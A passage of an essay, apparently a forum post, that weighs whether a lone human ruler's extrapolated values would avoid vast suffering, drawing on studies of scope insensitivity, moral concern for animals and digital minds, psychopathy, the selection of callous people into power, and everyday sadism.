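These bans don't show whether people would switch to a cheaper humane product, because nobody can sell them one yet. CSG Midwest says that, as of April 2026, no company was producing cultivated meat for sale in the United States. Even without bans, some shoppers might refuse it. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) lists safety, halal status and consumer trust among the remaining obstacles. But the bans count against West's view that making the future less ethical would require people to work against the grain, because legislators did that work quickly, before the product could compete with ordinary meat.

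Habryka's ruler would have less reason to ban it, because he wouldn't need farmers' votes and could protect their livelihoods. Only the appeal to culture would still apply to him. A ruler who loves the ranches of his childhood may want cows on them, which a factory that produces perfect steaks wouldn't provide. He could ask for contented cows, and would probably prefer them, but only if the idea occurred to him.

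### Which beings people think can feel

Someone can care about suffering in general and still cause a great deal of it by not recognising it. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies couldn't feel pain as adults do. These doctors cared about babies, and they also feared that anaesthetics would kill them, but their belief about pain made it easier to operate without anaesthetic.

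Self-interest may make such beliefs more attractive. In *The Role of Meat Consumption in the Denial of Moral Status and Mind to Meat Animals*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) randomly gave people either dried beef or cashew nuts to eat, then asked them about animals in what appeared to be a separate study. Those who had eaten beef thought fewer kinds of animal deserved moral concern and gave cows a lower moral status. This was a single experiment, but a ruler whose whole economy ran on possibly conscious workers would have a much stronger motive to believe they felt nothing than someone who had eaten a snack.

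People easily overlook animals that are unlike them, such as fish. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes the weight of the fish people catch and farm but not the number, as Our World in Data points out, so estimates of how many die each year are much less certain than those for land animals.

Habryka could reply that his ruler can learn any fact he likes, which would remove a lot of ignorance. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 58% of people thought most farmed animals were treated well, and a ruler could easily find out that this is false. It's less clear that he could find out whether a program feels anything. Scientists might know every detail of how the program works and still disagree, because they have no agreed theory of which physical processes produce feelings.

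Uncertainty about who can suffer weakens a small concern further. The ruler in the earlier calculations would give up 0.00001 units of output to prevent one unit of suffering. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that his workers can suffer, and reduces his concern in proportion, he will give up only one part in ten million of his output to replace them. If he treats a 1% chance as no chance, he won't give up anything.

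### Whether concern grows with numbers

Habryka's argument requires people's concern to keep growing with the number of victims, because a concern that stops growing can be strong enough to prevent a little suffering but too weak to prevent an enormous amount. The best-known evidence against this comes from a study by Desvousges and colleagues (1993). They told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. The group told about 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, the group told about 20,000 offered $78, and the group told about 200,000 offered $88.

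If concern grew at that rate without limit, a hundredfold increase in victims would raise it by 10%. A ruler who felt this way would give up only about 3.3 times as much to save all 10²⁵ minds around a star as to save one. This number extrapolates one survey far beyond its range and shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how badly ordinary reactions might guide a ruler of galaxies.

The bird study has weaknesses. The researchers also told people what share of all the birds would die, and the shares ranged from much less than 1% to about 2%, so all three problems may have sounded small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that people did offer more for larger benefits in most of them. They rarely offered proportionally more, but that is partly reasonable, because a person with $500 to spare can't pay a hundred times $80.

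Focusing on shares can distract people from numbers in another way. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1997), people thought a programme that would save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to a refugee camp was more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. Someone who thinks this way would be least concerned about suffering that affects a tiny fraction of a vast population, however many victims that fraction contained.

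Other experiments seemed to show that compassion can even shrink as the number of victims rises. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

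This result hasn't held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment online with about a thousand people and found no sign that one identified victim attracted more help than statistics did. Lee and Feeley (2016) had earlier combined 41 results from such experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a single victim and people's willingness to help. So there is much better evidence that concern grows too slowly as the number of victims rises than that it shrinks.

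People's responses also depend on whether they can compare the options. In most of these experiments each person saw only one number and could not tell whether 20,000 birds was a lot. Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that people who saw only one appeal gave more to save one identified sick child than to save a group of eight, but this preference disappeared when people had to choose between the two. A ruler comparing possible futures side by side would also be choosing between options. He would probably notice that a trillion victims are worse than a thousand, though he might not conclude that they are a billion times worse.

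### Wild animals and digital minds

A ruler could also cause suffering by promoting something else they value. One of West's commenters worried about "misguided benevolence", in which people who value nature take wild animals to other planets. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten, so a new ecosystem might contain more suffering than happiness.

West asked whether people who value both nature and the absence of suffering would still want both after thinking it through, and guessed that most would give up conservation wherever it really did more harm than good. Another commenter was less hopeful and expected people to do least about suffering they hadn't obviously caused. A third pointed out that wild animals would go on suffering if humanity died out, while surviving humans might one day help them. This point supports Habryka's preference for almost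 any human ruler over an empty future only if that empty future would still have wildlife.

Digital minds may have more sympathisers than one would expect. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that in 2023 about one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Thirty-eight percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported banning its development. A ban would prevent digital suffering, but the survey didn't establish that people supported it for that reason. They may have been more worried about their own safety. Like the people who said they would ban slaughterhouses, they also hadn't yet had to give up what they said they would ban.

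### Moret's argument for including other sentient beings

If human concern is this patchy, a process that extrapolates only what humans want may not protect other sentient beings. Moret makes this argument in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* about Yudkowsky's original proposal, which would combine the extrapolated wishes of all living humans. Under that proposal, animals and digital minds would count only as much as humans turned out to care about them.

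Moret compares this with two proposals that nearly everyone would reject. One would extrapolate only the wishes of men, and the other only those of the chief executive whose company built the AI. The executive might care about everyone equally, but the rest of us would have good reason not to rely on that. Habryka's scenario is very close to the second proposal, with Putin in place of the executive, so on Moret's reasoning most humans would be as exposed as chickens.

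He thinks chickens would still be worse off, because people tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them. His main evidence is factory farming. He argues that if men had treated women as humans treat farmed animals, we would be much more afraid of a future based on men's wishes alone.

He adds that non-humans would be easier to harm on an enormous scale, even if people cared about them as much as about other humans:

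- Copying a digital mind probably takes far fewer resources than raising a human child.
- Wild animals go on breeding and suffering without anybody's involvement, whereas suffering humans try to change their situation and somebody has to stop them.
- A human can say that something hurts, but it may be hard to tell whether an insect or a program is suffering.

Moret proposes that the AI should extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, adding new beings as they come into existence. If someone simulated a world full of miserable creatures, their wish to stop suffering would immediately influence what the AI did. He warns against having the AI serve whoever would exist after it acted, because it could then create many minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, and ignore everyone else.

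According to Moret, Yudkowsky answers that if animals ought to count, humans who had thought for long enough would want them to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly argues that people's preferences already include the welfare of animals, and that an AI with more foresight than us might serve those preferences better. He also thinks it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than people do.

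This reply has some historical support. One of West's commenters mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of moral concern, which over the centuries has come to include more kinds of people and, increasingly, animals. Another called the change slow and patchy, and said that about 30 million people are still slaves. The number of animals in factory farms also rose enormously in the same decades that more people came to object to factory farming. If that is a guide, wider concern may not be enough unless people also become more willing to give things up.

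Moret admits that his proposal has risks. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to notice their suffering, or an error might reverse its goal. Pushing for the proposal could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He is less worried that predators' wishes would lead the AI to act violently, since their victims' wishes would count too.

The outcome would also depend heavily on how much say each being had. There are roughly two million ants for every human, so if ants were sentient and each had an equal say, people would have almost no influence on the future. If an ant's say depended on how much humans cared about ants, the proposal would lose much of its purpose.

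Under a lone ruler, Moret's proposal would still depend mostly on whether the ruler cared about other beings. Putin would adopt it only if he already wanted the wishes of animals and digital minds to limit his own, and someone who wanted that would be unlikely to mistreat them anyway. The proposal could still help a ruler who meant well but knew that his sympathies were unreliable, because the AI would go on protecting beings he had forgotten about or never learned to recognise.

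## Whether people with intact minds ever lack concern

A ruler with no sympathy at all, rather than sympathy with gaps, would have no reason to accept even the smallest loss to avoid suffering, so Habryka's argument would fail wherever suffering is useful. Habryka claims in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that people with intact minds are unlikely to be like this, but the meaning of that claim depends heavily on how one reads "intact".

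### What "intact" could mean

A neurologist might call a mind intact if the brain has no injury, tumour or disease. By this standard most callous people have intact minds. The best studied of them are people with psychopathy, a personality pattern that combines callousness and a lack of guilt with manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Violent offenders with psychopathy tend to have less dense grey matter in parts of the frontal lobes and the insula, but so do callous people with no criminal record. Healthy brains vary, and it's hard to say where variation becomes damage without looking at how the person behaves.

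A psychiatrist might count a mind as intact if the person has no personality disorder, but this makes Habryka's claim partly circular, because callousness and lack of remorse are among the signs of psychopathy. If a mind counts as damaged because it lacks concern, then intact minds have concern by definition. We still wouldn't know how many people lack concern, which is what matters to anyone living under a ruler.

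Diagnoses often depend on whether a trait causes problems for the person who has it. Trull and colleagues (2010) analysed a survey of 43,093 American adults and found that 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if the diagnosis required at least one symptom to cause distress or difficulty, but only 1.0% did if it required every symptom to do so. A dictator whose narcissistic traits caused him no distress or difficulty could therefore have all of them without meeting the criteria for the disorder.

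Habryka mostly seems to count a mind as intact if it works well enough for a demanding job. He writes that powerful positions "can't afford much brokenness" in the people who hold them. On this definition, his claim isn't circular, because it could turn out to be false. *Notes on Psychopathy* considers that possibility. If psychopaths were healthy people who could acquire wealth and power, nobody could dismiss them as "broken", and human kindness would look more fragile than many people assume.

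### What people give up to spare a stranger pain

The most direct evidence of ordinary concern comes from experiments in which people can earn money by hurting someone. Crockett and colleagues (2014) recruited 80 pairs of adults and gave everyone mildly painful electric shocks, adjusted to each person's tolerance. One member of each pair, the decider, then made about 150 choices alone, such as whether to take £10 with 7 shocks or £15 with 10 shocks. The decider would get the shocks in half the choices and an anonymous partner would get them in the other half, but the decider would keep the money either way. The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

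According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare a stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. The deciders knew their choices would remain secret, so fear of retaliation can't easily explain the difference.

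These amounts are far more than Habryka's argument requires. In the earlier model with logarithmic values, one unit of suffering was as bad for the ruler as losing one part in 100,000 of everything he had, which would be 40p for someone with £40,000. People may not treat money in a laboratory as they treat their savings, and a mild shock may be much less than one unit of suffering, but the comparison suggests that ordinary concern is not "cosmically minuscule".

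Other experiments have found the same pattern. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), by the same group, reports that people who had taken a placebo gave up about 10p more per shock to spare strangers than to spare themselves. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks and money, in which people chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% when they were for themselves.

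People are less generous when helping others means accepting pain themselves. Volz, in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017), replicated Crockett's result but found that people were reluctant to accept shocks to benefit someone else. Volz calls this "egoistically biased altruism". Habryka's ruler would give up output rather than accept pain, so Crockett's experiment is closer to his situation.

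People also behave worse than they expect to. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2012) describes a survey that asked whether people would be more or less willing to hurt someone for money if the money and pain were real. The researchers expected respondents to say less willing, and expected an experiment to show the opposite. In the experiment, people who faced a real choice between money and another person's pain did take more of the money than people who only imagined the choice. The online results above may therefore exaggerate how much people care, though Crockett's original experiment used real shocks.

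The greatest difficulty for Habryka is that these results are averages. If 5% of Crockett's deciders had given up nothing and the rest had given up about 42p per shock, the average would still have been 40p. Even if all 80 deciders had shown some concern, up to about 3.7% of the wider population could still have had none, at the usual 95% confidence level. The experiment shows that most people care about a stranger's pain, but it's too small to show that nearly everyone does.

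### People who give nothing

The dictator game provides apparent evidence that a lack of concern is common. A researcher gives one player some money and lets them share it with a stranger, who has no say. *Dictator Games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that players gave away about 28% of the money on average, but about 36% of them gave nothing.

Giving nothing in this game doesn't show indifference to suffering, because the stranger isn't in pain and leaves no poorer than they arrived. Someone could keep all the money and still refuse to shock anyone for money. Crockett's participants behaved rather like this, giving up considerable sums to spare strangers pain but donating only about 20% of their winnings to charity. The Psychologist, a British magazine, similarly suggests that a body in pain provokes a kind of empathy that another person's lack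 of money does not.

Giving doesn't reliably show concern either. When List (2007) let players take money from the stranger as well as give it, far fewer gave anything. People may usually give partly to avoid looking mean when the only alternative is giving nothing. The dictator game is therefore poor evidence for either side, though it does show that people differ a great deal.

### How common psychopathy is

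Estimates of how many people have psychopathy depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples of adults, 11,497 people in all. Across all the measures, 4.5% counted as psychopaths (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). When only the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) was used, 1.2% did (0% to 3.7%). If 1.2% is right, there are about 70 million adult psychopaths in the world.

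The PCL-R has 20 items, such as impulsiveness, lying and lack of empathy. An assessor scores each from 0 to 2, and a total of 30 out of 40 is the usual threshold for psychopathy. Critics say the test gives too much weight to crime. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay on compassion in AI, cites estimates that psychopaths are about 1% of the population but 15–25% of prisoners. Breaking the law raises a person's score, which must explain part of this difference. Callous people who never commit a crime, or never get caught, are easier to miss, and they are the kind most likely to gain power.

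The checklist can also label people who do have concern as psychopaths. The philosopher Heidi Maibom points out that lack of empathy is only one of the 20 items, and that the checklist uses a broader definition of empathy than many philosophers and psychologists do. Four items deal mainly with feelings and conscience: callousness, lack of remorse, shallow emotions and refusal to accept responsibility. Someone who scored 0 on all four could still score 32 on the others, enough to be labelled a psychopath. Few people would have such a profile, because the traits tend to go together, but the number of psychopaths still isn't a count of people without concern.

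Asking people directly gives higher figures. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a short questionnaire on the Dark Factor, Moshagen and colleagues' term for a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. About 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, including 3.6% who strongly disagreed. About 11% disagreed that they find it hard to see someone suffer.

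Some of these people may have answered carelessly, and others may have wanted to seem tough. A nurse used to seeing people in pain could honestly disagree that it was hard to watch, and still work all night to relieve it. But callous people have reasons to lie, and any ambitious person would know which answers look bad. These surveys suggest that weak emotional reactions to suffering are fairly common, but they don't measure how many people would refuse to give up a penny to prevent it.

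### Psychopaths who feel more when asked

Meffert and colleagues (2013) found signs that psychopaths can respond to other people's pain when they try. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched films of two hands caressing, hitting, pushing away or neutrally touching each other. At first, when no one had been told what the experiment was about, the offenders showed less activity than the others in brain areas that also respond when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference became much smaller.

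The offenders had committed violent crimes such as rape and murder, but courts had held them not responsible because of their diagnosis. Christian Keysers, the neuroscientist who led the research, said in TribLive's newspaper report *Study* that psychopaths "do have empathy; it's just that it's not always on".

Scientists disagree about this interpretation. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls it somewhat speculative because it relies entirely on brain activity, but consistent with other research. *Rational, emotional, or both* cites work by Drayton and colleagues in which psychopathic people didn't automatically take another person's perspective but could do so deliberately.

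A larger experiment was less encouraging. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. The most psychopathic prisoners showed strong brain responses when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined someone else in pain. Prisoners who scored higher for traits such as callousness and manipulation had weaker responses to the other person's pain in the amygdala and insula, which are involved in emotion.

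Decety and colleagues also found that, among the most psychopathic prisoners, those with higher scores for these traits had a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they imagined others in pain. This area responds to rewards, so some of the men may have enjoyed what they imagined. But it's also active in many other situations, so a scan can't show whether they did.

Neither experiment measured whether the men wanted other people to suffer less. A con artist may understand how a victim feels and use that knowledge to cheat them, while someone with weak emotions might decide on principle that pain is bad. *Not just for therapy chatbots* doubts that this second case is common, and argues that people who don't care about individuals tend not to care about humanity either.

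It would help to know whether psychopaths treat people better after trying to feel what those people feel. *Rational, emotional, or both* describes this as an open question for moral dilemmas. In its experiment, some psychopathic traits were associated with greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, but the emotional traits were associated with less willingness. Both links appeared only when participants also received feedback about emotions. People who count as psychopaths because of different traits may therefore make opposite choices.

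Crockett's experiment comes closer to measuring concern, because it tested how much money people required to allow pain. Deciders with more psychopathic traits were more willing to hurt the stranger for money, but they were also more willing to accept shocks themselves. They may have minded pain less, whoever felt it, which would mean they gave suffering a low weight, though not necessarily zero.

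### When brain damage removes concern

Some people seem to lose much of their concern for others after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Krajbich and colleagues (2009) had six such patients play the dictator game and other economic games. The patients gave significantly less than healthy players and were less trustworthy, although they had normal expectations about what other people would do. This suggests that they understood what others wanted but cared less about it.

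Brain damage in early childhood can have worse effects. Anderson and colleagues (1999) described a young woman and a young man, one of whom had been run over by a car at 15 months and the other of whom had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole, showed little or no guilt, and could not hold down a job or plan for the future. The woman had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to its needs.

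Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference in moral judgements. People with early damage to the region were unusually willing to approve of breaking rules or hurting others for their own benefit, as were people with psychopathy. People whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did. Perhaps the region helps children learn to care about others, and adults can keep some of what they learned if the region is later damaged.

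These cases give some support to Habryka's view that people who completely lack concern would struggle to keep a demanding job. But the damaged brain region also helps people plan and learn from bad decisions, so damage to it could remove both concern and competence even if competence doesn't depend on concern. Someone else could plan well but never have developed much sympathy. The two young adults had normal intelligence, so human intelligence doesn't guarantee concern.

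### Habryka's doubts about psychopathy

Habryka distrusts much of this research. He wrote in the comments that he had looked into it several times and had always found the evidence that some people are completely indifferent to others disappointing. He thinks people want to believe in categorically evil individuals, and that this can affect researchers too. Since most things in biology lie on a spectrum, he would be surprised if psychopathy didn't, and he said he doesn't believe in "most neat psychopathologies".

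He is probably right that no sharp line separates psychopaths from everyone else, since a PCL-R score of 29 isn't very different from a score of 30. But one commenter replied that a spectrum still has a tail. Another, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, described a spectrum that runs from compassion through indifference to pleasure in other people's misfortune. If concern can vary continuously from positive to negative, some people must be at or near zero, and others may be below it.

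Whether concern for suffering can fall to zero or below is an empirical question. Concern might be like height, which varies but is never zero, if evolution gave every healthy person some minimum. Or it might be like a liking for spicy food, which can become a dislike. People who enjoy hurting others, discussed in the next section, suggest that at least some attitudes to suffering go below zero.

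Another commenter guessed that many people don't really love anyone, enjoy power and are at best indifferent to the suffering they cause. Habryka answered that this matches almost none of the biographies he has read of powerful people. He accepts that many people enjoy power and are substantially indifferent to the suffering of those under them, but he thinks it would take more than this to squander the future.

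Habryka's position is more plausible because he denies only that anyone is indifferent to everybody else. Even one of his critics thought that people with psychopathic traits may feel some fondness for "a person (or animal) or two". But such fondness would do very little to protect anyone else. A ruler who cared only about his daughter and his dog would fit Habryka's description, yet he would have no reason to accept a loss of even one part in a billion to spare his workers.

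The ruler's concern has to extend to strangers if it is to protect workers he has never met. Crockett's experiment is good evidence that most people have this kind of concern, but stories about dictators who were kind to their friends are not. Habryka doesn't seem to distinguish concern for strangers from concern for friends when he cites Putin's having friends and people he loves.

In another forum discussion, one writer guessed that about 99% of humanity, and about 95% of people leading projects to build very advanced AI, have more empathy than sadism. A sceptic replied that roughly 6% of people are narcissists, 4% are sadists and 1–10% are psychopaths, depending on the criteria. Allowing for overlap, the sceptic estimated that 8–10% have at least one of these traits.

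These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a vain person can still have more empathy than sadism. The sceptic's figures measure how many people have worrying traits, not how many would prefer that others suffer. But the 99% figure was only a guess, and nobody has directly measured the balance between empathy and sadism. Even if empathy outweighs sadism, it might not do so by enough to justify the loss of output.

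### Whether power goes to callous people

People who lack concern could be common among rulers even if they are rare overall. Habryka replies that reaching the top selects mostly for competence. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that callous rulers are rare, because the selection is so extreme that even a slight tendency to favour callousness can make them much more common.

Choosing one ruler from 100 million adults is like halving the number of candidates nearly 27 times. If 1.2% of the candidates were psychopaths, and the first five or six halvings removed only people who weren't, about 2.4 million candidates would remain, half of them psychopaths. The other 21 halvings could then select purely for competence, and the ruler would still have an even chance of being a psychopath. So even if Habryka is right that about four fifths of the selection goes into competence, he could be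 wrong about what most rulers are like.

Selection for callousness is probably much weaker than this in ordinary organisations. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. Suppose psychopathic traits and the ability to become a leader both follow a bell curve, and a ruler is the one person in 100 million with the most of that ability. The typical ruler would then be more psychopathic than about 65% of people, and about 3% of rulers would be above the 1.2% threshold. The correlation would have to be about 0.23 to put the typical ruler at the 90th percentile, where Habryka places Putin for evil.

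Some studies of business suggest stronger selection. Sanz-García and colleagues found a prevalence of 12.9% in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives, nearly three times their overall figure. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 professionals whom companies had chosen for management training, and about 4% scored 30 or more on a version of the PCL-R. Their companies rated those with more psychopathic traits higher on charisma and communication but lower on performance and teamwork. This counts against Habryka's view that powerful positions quickly expose a damaged mind, since these people were doing well in their careers despite lower ratings for performance.

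Autocracies may select for different traits than companies do. As *Not just for therapy chatbots* notes, Nai and Toros (2020) found that autocrats scored higher than other leaders for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). These scores came from experts who judged the leaders at a distance. The experts may have relied partly on the hostile reporting that Habryka distrusts, and they may have attributed ruthless acts to personality when any autocrat would have to do the same to survive.

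Several of Habryka's commenters doubted that competence and callousness are separate in this setting. One argued that people reach the top of a hierarchy by preventing their rivals from organising against them, and that Stalin did this through paranoia. A kinder and more trusting Stalin might have lost. Another thought that ordinary people avoid power because they find it painful to hurt others or fail to help them, so power appeals more to people who don't mind. On this account, callous people would be overrepresented among the candidates before any competition began.

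Impulsiveness works in the opposite direction. Many psychopaths are reckless and plan badly, so they tend to end up in prison rather than in government. If Habryka is right that high office requires self-control, that requirement would exclude many of them, but not someone who was callous, patient and careful. Such a person might have an advantage over equally patient rivals who felt guilty.

Hereditary monarchs offer a rough comparison, because they inherit power instead of competing for it. The writer who made the 99% estimate thought many had been fairly good rulers and many others very bad, often because the people around them cared only about their own status and ignored the commoners. Nobody seems to have systematically compared how callous hereditary and self-made rulers were. If self-made rulers were no more callous, that would be good evidence for Habryka's view that the climb to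 power selects mainly for competence.

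## People who want others to suffer

An indifferent ruler causes suffering only when it is useful to him, but one who wants suffering for its own sake will use up resources to cause it. Such a ruler may love his children and treat strangers generously, and still want his enemies in agony for as long as he can keep them alive.

### Weighing kindness against cruelty

A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 essay, suggested judging people by their empathy minus their sadism. The commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, but put the chance of getting such a person as ruler at about 10%, reasoning that psychopaths tend to seek power.

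Subtracting a ruler's hatred from his affection works if he feels both toward the same people, but his affection for everyone else doesn't help the one man he hates. The result also depends on how each feeling grows as he gets richer.

Suppose a ruler values goods by their logarithm, as in the earlier model, and values having victims in the same way but a thousandth as much. He will then spend about a thousandth of his resources on victims, however much he owns. Around a star that could support 10²⁵ minds, that means about 10²² victims, if a victim needs the same resources as anyone else.

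Suppose he also has some concern for suffering. If each new victim troubles him as much as the first, a weight of 0.00001 on that concern is enough to make him stop at about 100 victims. If his concern instead grows with the logarithm of the number of victims, as his taste for them does, and is half as strong as that taste, it only halves the number.

The worst case is a desire for victims that never levels off. Someone who put a weight of 0.00001 on each victim and had no concern for suffering would keep 100,000 units of resources for goods and spend the rest on victims. Habryka is therefore right if kindness keeps growing after cruelty has levelled off. But the survey about drowning birds suggests that kindness can level off early too, so a great deal depends on whether and when cruelty levels off.

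### Four motives

People want others to suffer for several reasons, and these differ in how many victims they call for.

| Motive | Who has to suffer | What might limit the number |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in cruelty | Almost anyone | How many victims he has time to enjoy |
| Vengeance | People who wronged him | How many people wronged him |
| Belief in deserved punishment | Wrongdoers | How many people he counts as wrongdoers |
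| Enjoyment of domination | Subjects or rivals | How many people he cares about impressing |

One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* suggested a useful way to test a desire, which is to ask whether you would still have it if satisfying it stopped making you feel good. People stop watching films they don't enjoy, but parents keep looking after their children even when it is miserable. The commenter thought lording power over others is more like watching films. The same must be true of hurting people for pleasure. But someone who believes murderers deserve to suffer may want them punished without enjoying it.

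A ruler who torments people for enjoyment is limited by the time he has to enjoy it. If he tormented a new victim every day for a million years, he would have about 365 million victims, which is horrifying but a minute fraction of the minds around one star. But a belief about what wrongdoers deserve also applies to people he will never meet. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues make a similar point about moral goals in general. They think most selfish people would be happy with a galaxy or two, whereas people with moral goals care about what happens in the rest.

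### Experiments on everyday cruelty

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports well-known experiments on cruelty in ordinary people. In one, the researchers told 71 people that they were studying tolerance for challenging jobs, and let each choose one of four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting a hand in painfully cold water. Those who chose to kill bugs had to drop live woodlice into a modified coffee grinder. The woodlice had names, including Muffin and Tootsie, and a hidden barrier kept them safe.

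Nineteen people chose to kill. People who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose it, and UBC News (2013) reports that their pleasure seemed to rise with the number of bugs they killed. But every alternative was unpleasant, so some of the nineteen may have chosen killing woodlice because they disliked toilets and cold water more. Attitudes to the victim also matter. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, cites an experiment in which people who felt more similar to the bugs killed fewer of them.

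The second study comes closer to measuring a desire to hurt people. Participants played a computer game against an opponent who never provoked them, and they could blast the opponent with loud noise. When blasting was easy, people who scored high for sadism, psychopathy or other unpleasant traits did more of it. In another version, participants first had to do a boring job, which the British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* describes as crossing out letters in a Latin text. Only the sadists were willing to do this for the chance to hurt someone, and only they turned up the noise once they realised that the opponent wouldn't fight back.

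A merely callous person wouldn't do tedious work to hurt a stranger, so this result is good evidence that some people put a positive value on another person's discomfort. It doesn't show how much they value it, because a burst of noise is far milder than torture. Buckels and her colleagues also didn't test whether anyone would work ten times as long to hurt ten times as many people, which the argument about scale depends on.

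Sadism questionnaires probably exaggerate how many people enjoy cruelty. Some ask whether watching a fist-fight is exciting, and a boxing fan could agree without wanting anyone to suffer. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) asked people to react to short descriptions of someone causing emotional harm. Scores on a common sadism questionnaire correlated at 0.37 with willingness to do similar harm, but at only 0.13 with feeling good about it. Many people who count as everyday sadists may therefore be more willing than most to hurt others, but get little enjoyment from it.

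People who do enjoy others' suffering apparently need it to be real. Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) ran eight studies with 2,255 participants and found that sadistic people got more pleasure from aggression when they believed the victim was suffering. This counts against Habryka's hope that the ideal victim would be a mind with little capacity to suffer, since the ruler would know the difference. The sadistic participants also felt worse afterwards, which might put some people off cruelty but might lead others to look for another victim.

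### Paying to harm strangers

Economists have found a milder kind of hostility in a large share of people. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) gave players different amounts of money, partly through undeserved bonuses, and let them anonymously destroy one another's money. Destroying £1 of someone else's money cost a player between 2p and 25p. More than 60% of players destroyed some, and together they eliminated about half of everyone's earnings, with the richest players losing the most.

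Envy or a sense of unfairness could explain much of this, but people also destroy each other's money when nobody has an unfair advantage. Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) gave two players the same amount and let each secretly destroy some of the other's. When victims couldn't tell whether the other player or chance had caused the loss, players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found large differences between countries. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put them in a shared project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token put in. After seeing the others' contributions, a player could give up one token to take three away from another member.

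Players everywhere punished people who contributed little. In Boston and Melbourne they rarely punished anyone who had contributed as much as they had or more, but in Muscat and Athens they often did. Punishing these contributors was more common where people had weaker norms of civic cooperation and less confidence in the rule of law. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round may have been taking revenge in the next, although they couldn't tell who had punished them.

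These experiments show that many ordinary people will give something up to make a stranger worse off. However, losing a few pounds is not suffering, and the players were competing with people who might get ahead of them or punish them. Habryka's ruler has already beaten everybody, so if his hostility comes from rivalry, he has much less reason for it than the players did. He may still remember the people who punished him while he was gaining power.

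In the Dark Factor survey described earlier, over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering alongside them. The question did not specify how much suffering or how many people, so an angry person might have agreed while thinking of just one person, such as an ex-husband.

### One Bob or trillions

Habryka thinks a man who hates Bob would be satisfied with making only one Bob suffer. Research on revenge gives this some support. Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011) found that people who took revenge on a partner who had treated them unfairly were satisfied mainly when the partner acknowledged having deserved it. One Bob who understands why he is suffering can provide that acknowledgement, so creating a trillion copies of him would add nothing.

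Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the paper on s-risks described earlier, replied that Habryka's account of hatred is too intellectual. In Sotala's account, someone obsessed with Bob doesn't consider whether a copy is really Bob. Anything connected with Bob infuriates them and makes them want to hurt Bob more. Once Bob is in as much pain as possible, only making another Bob feels like hurting him further. Each copy brings a moment's relief, but then the anger returns and they make another.

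People burn effigies of politicians they hate without any theory of personal identity, so treating a copy of Bob as Bob may come naturally. Revenge often fails to satisfy. The psychologist Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues (2008) let some players punish a cheat in a game. The punishers expected to feel better, but they felt worse than players who had no chance to punish, and they kept thinking about the cheat more.

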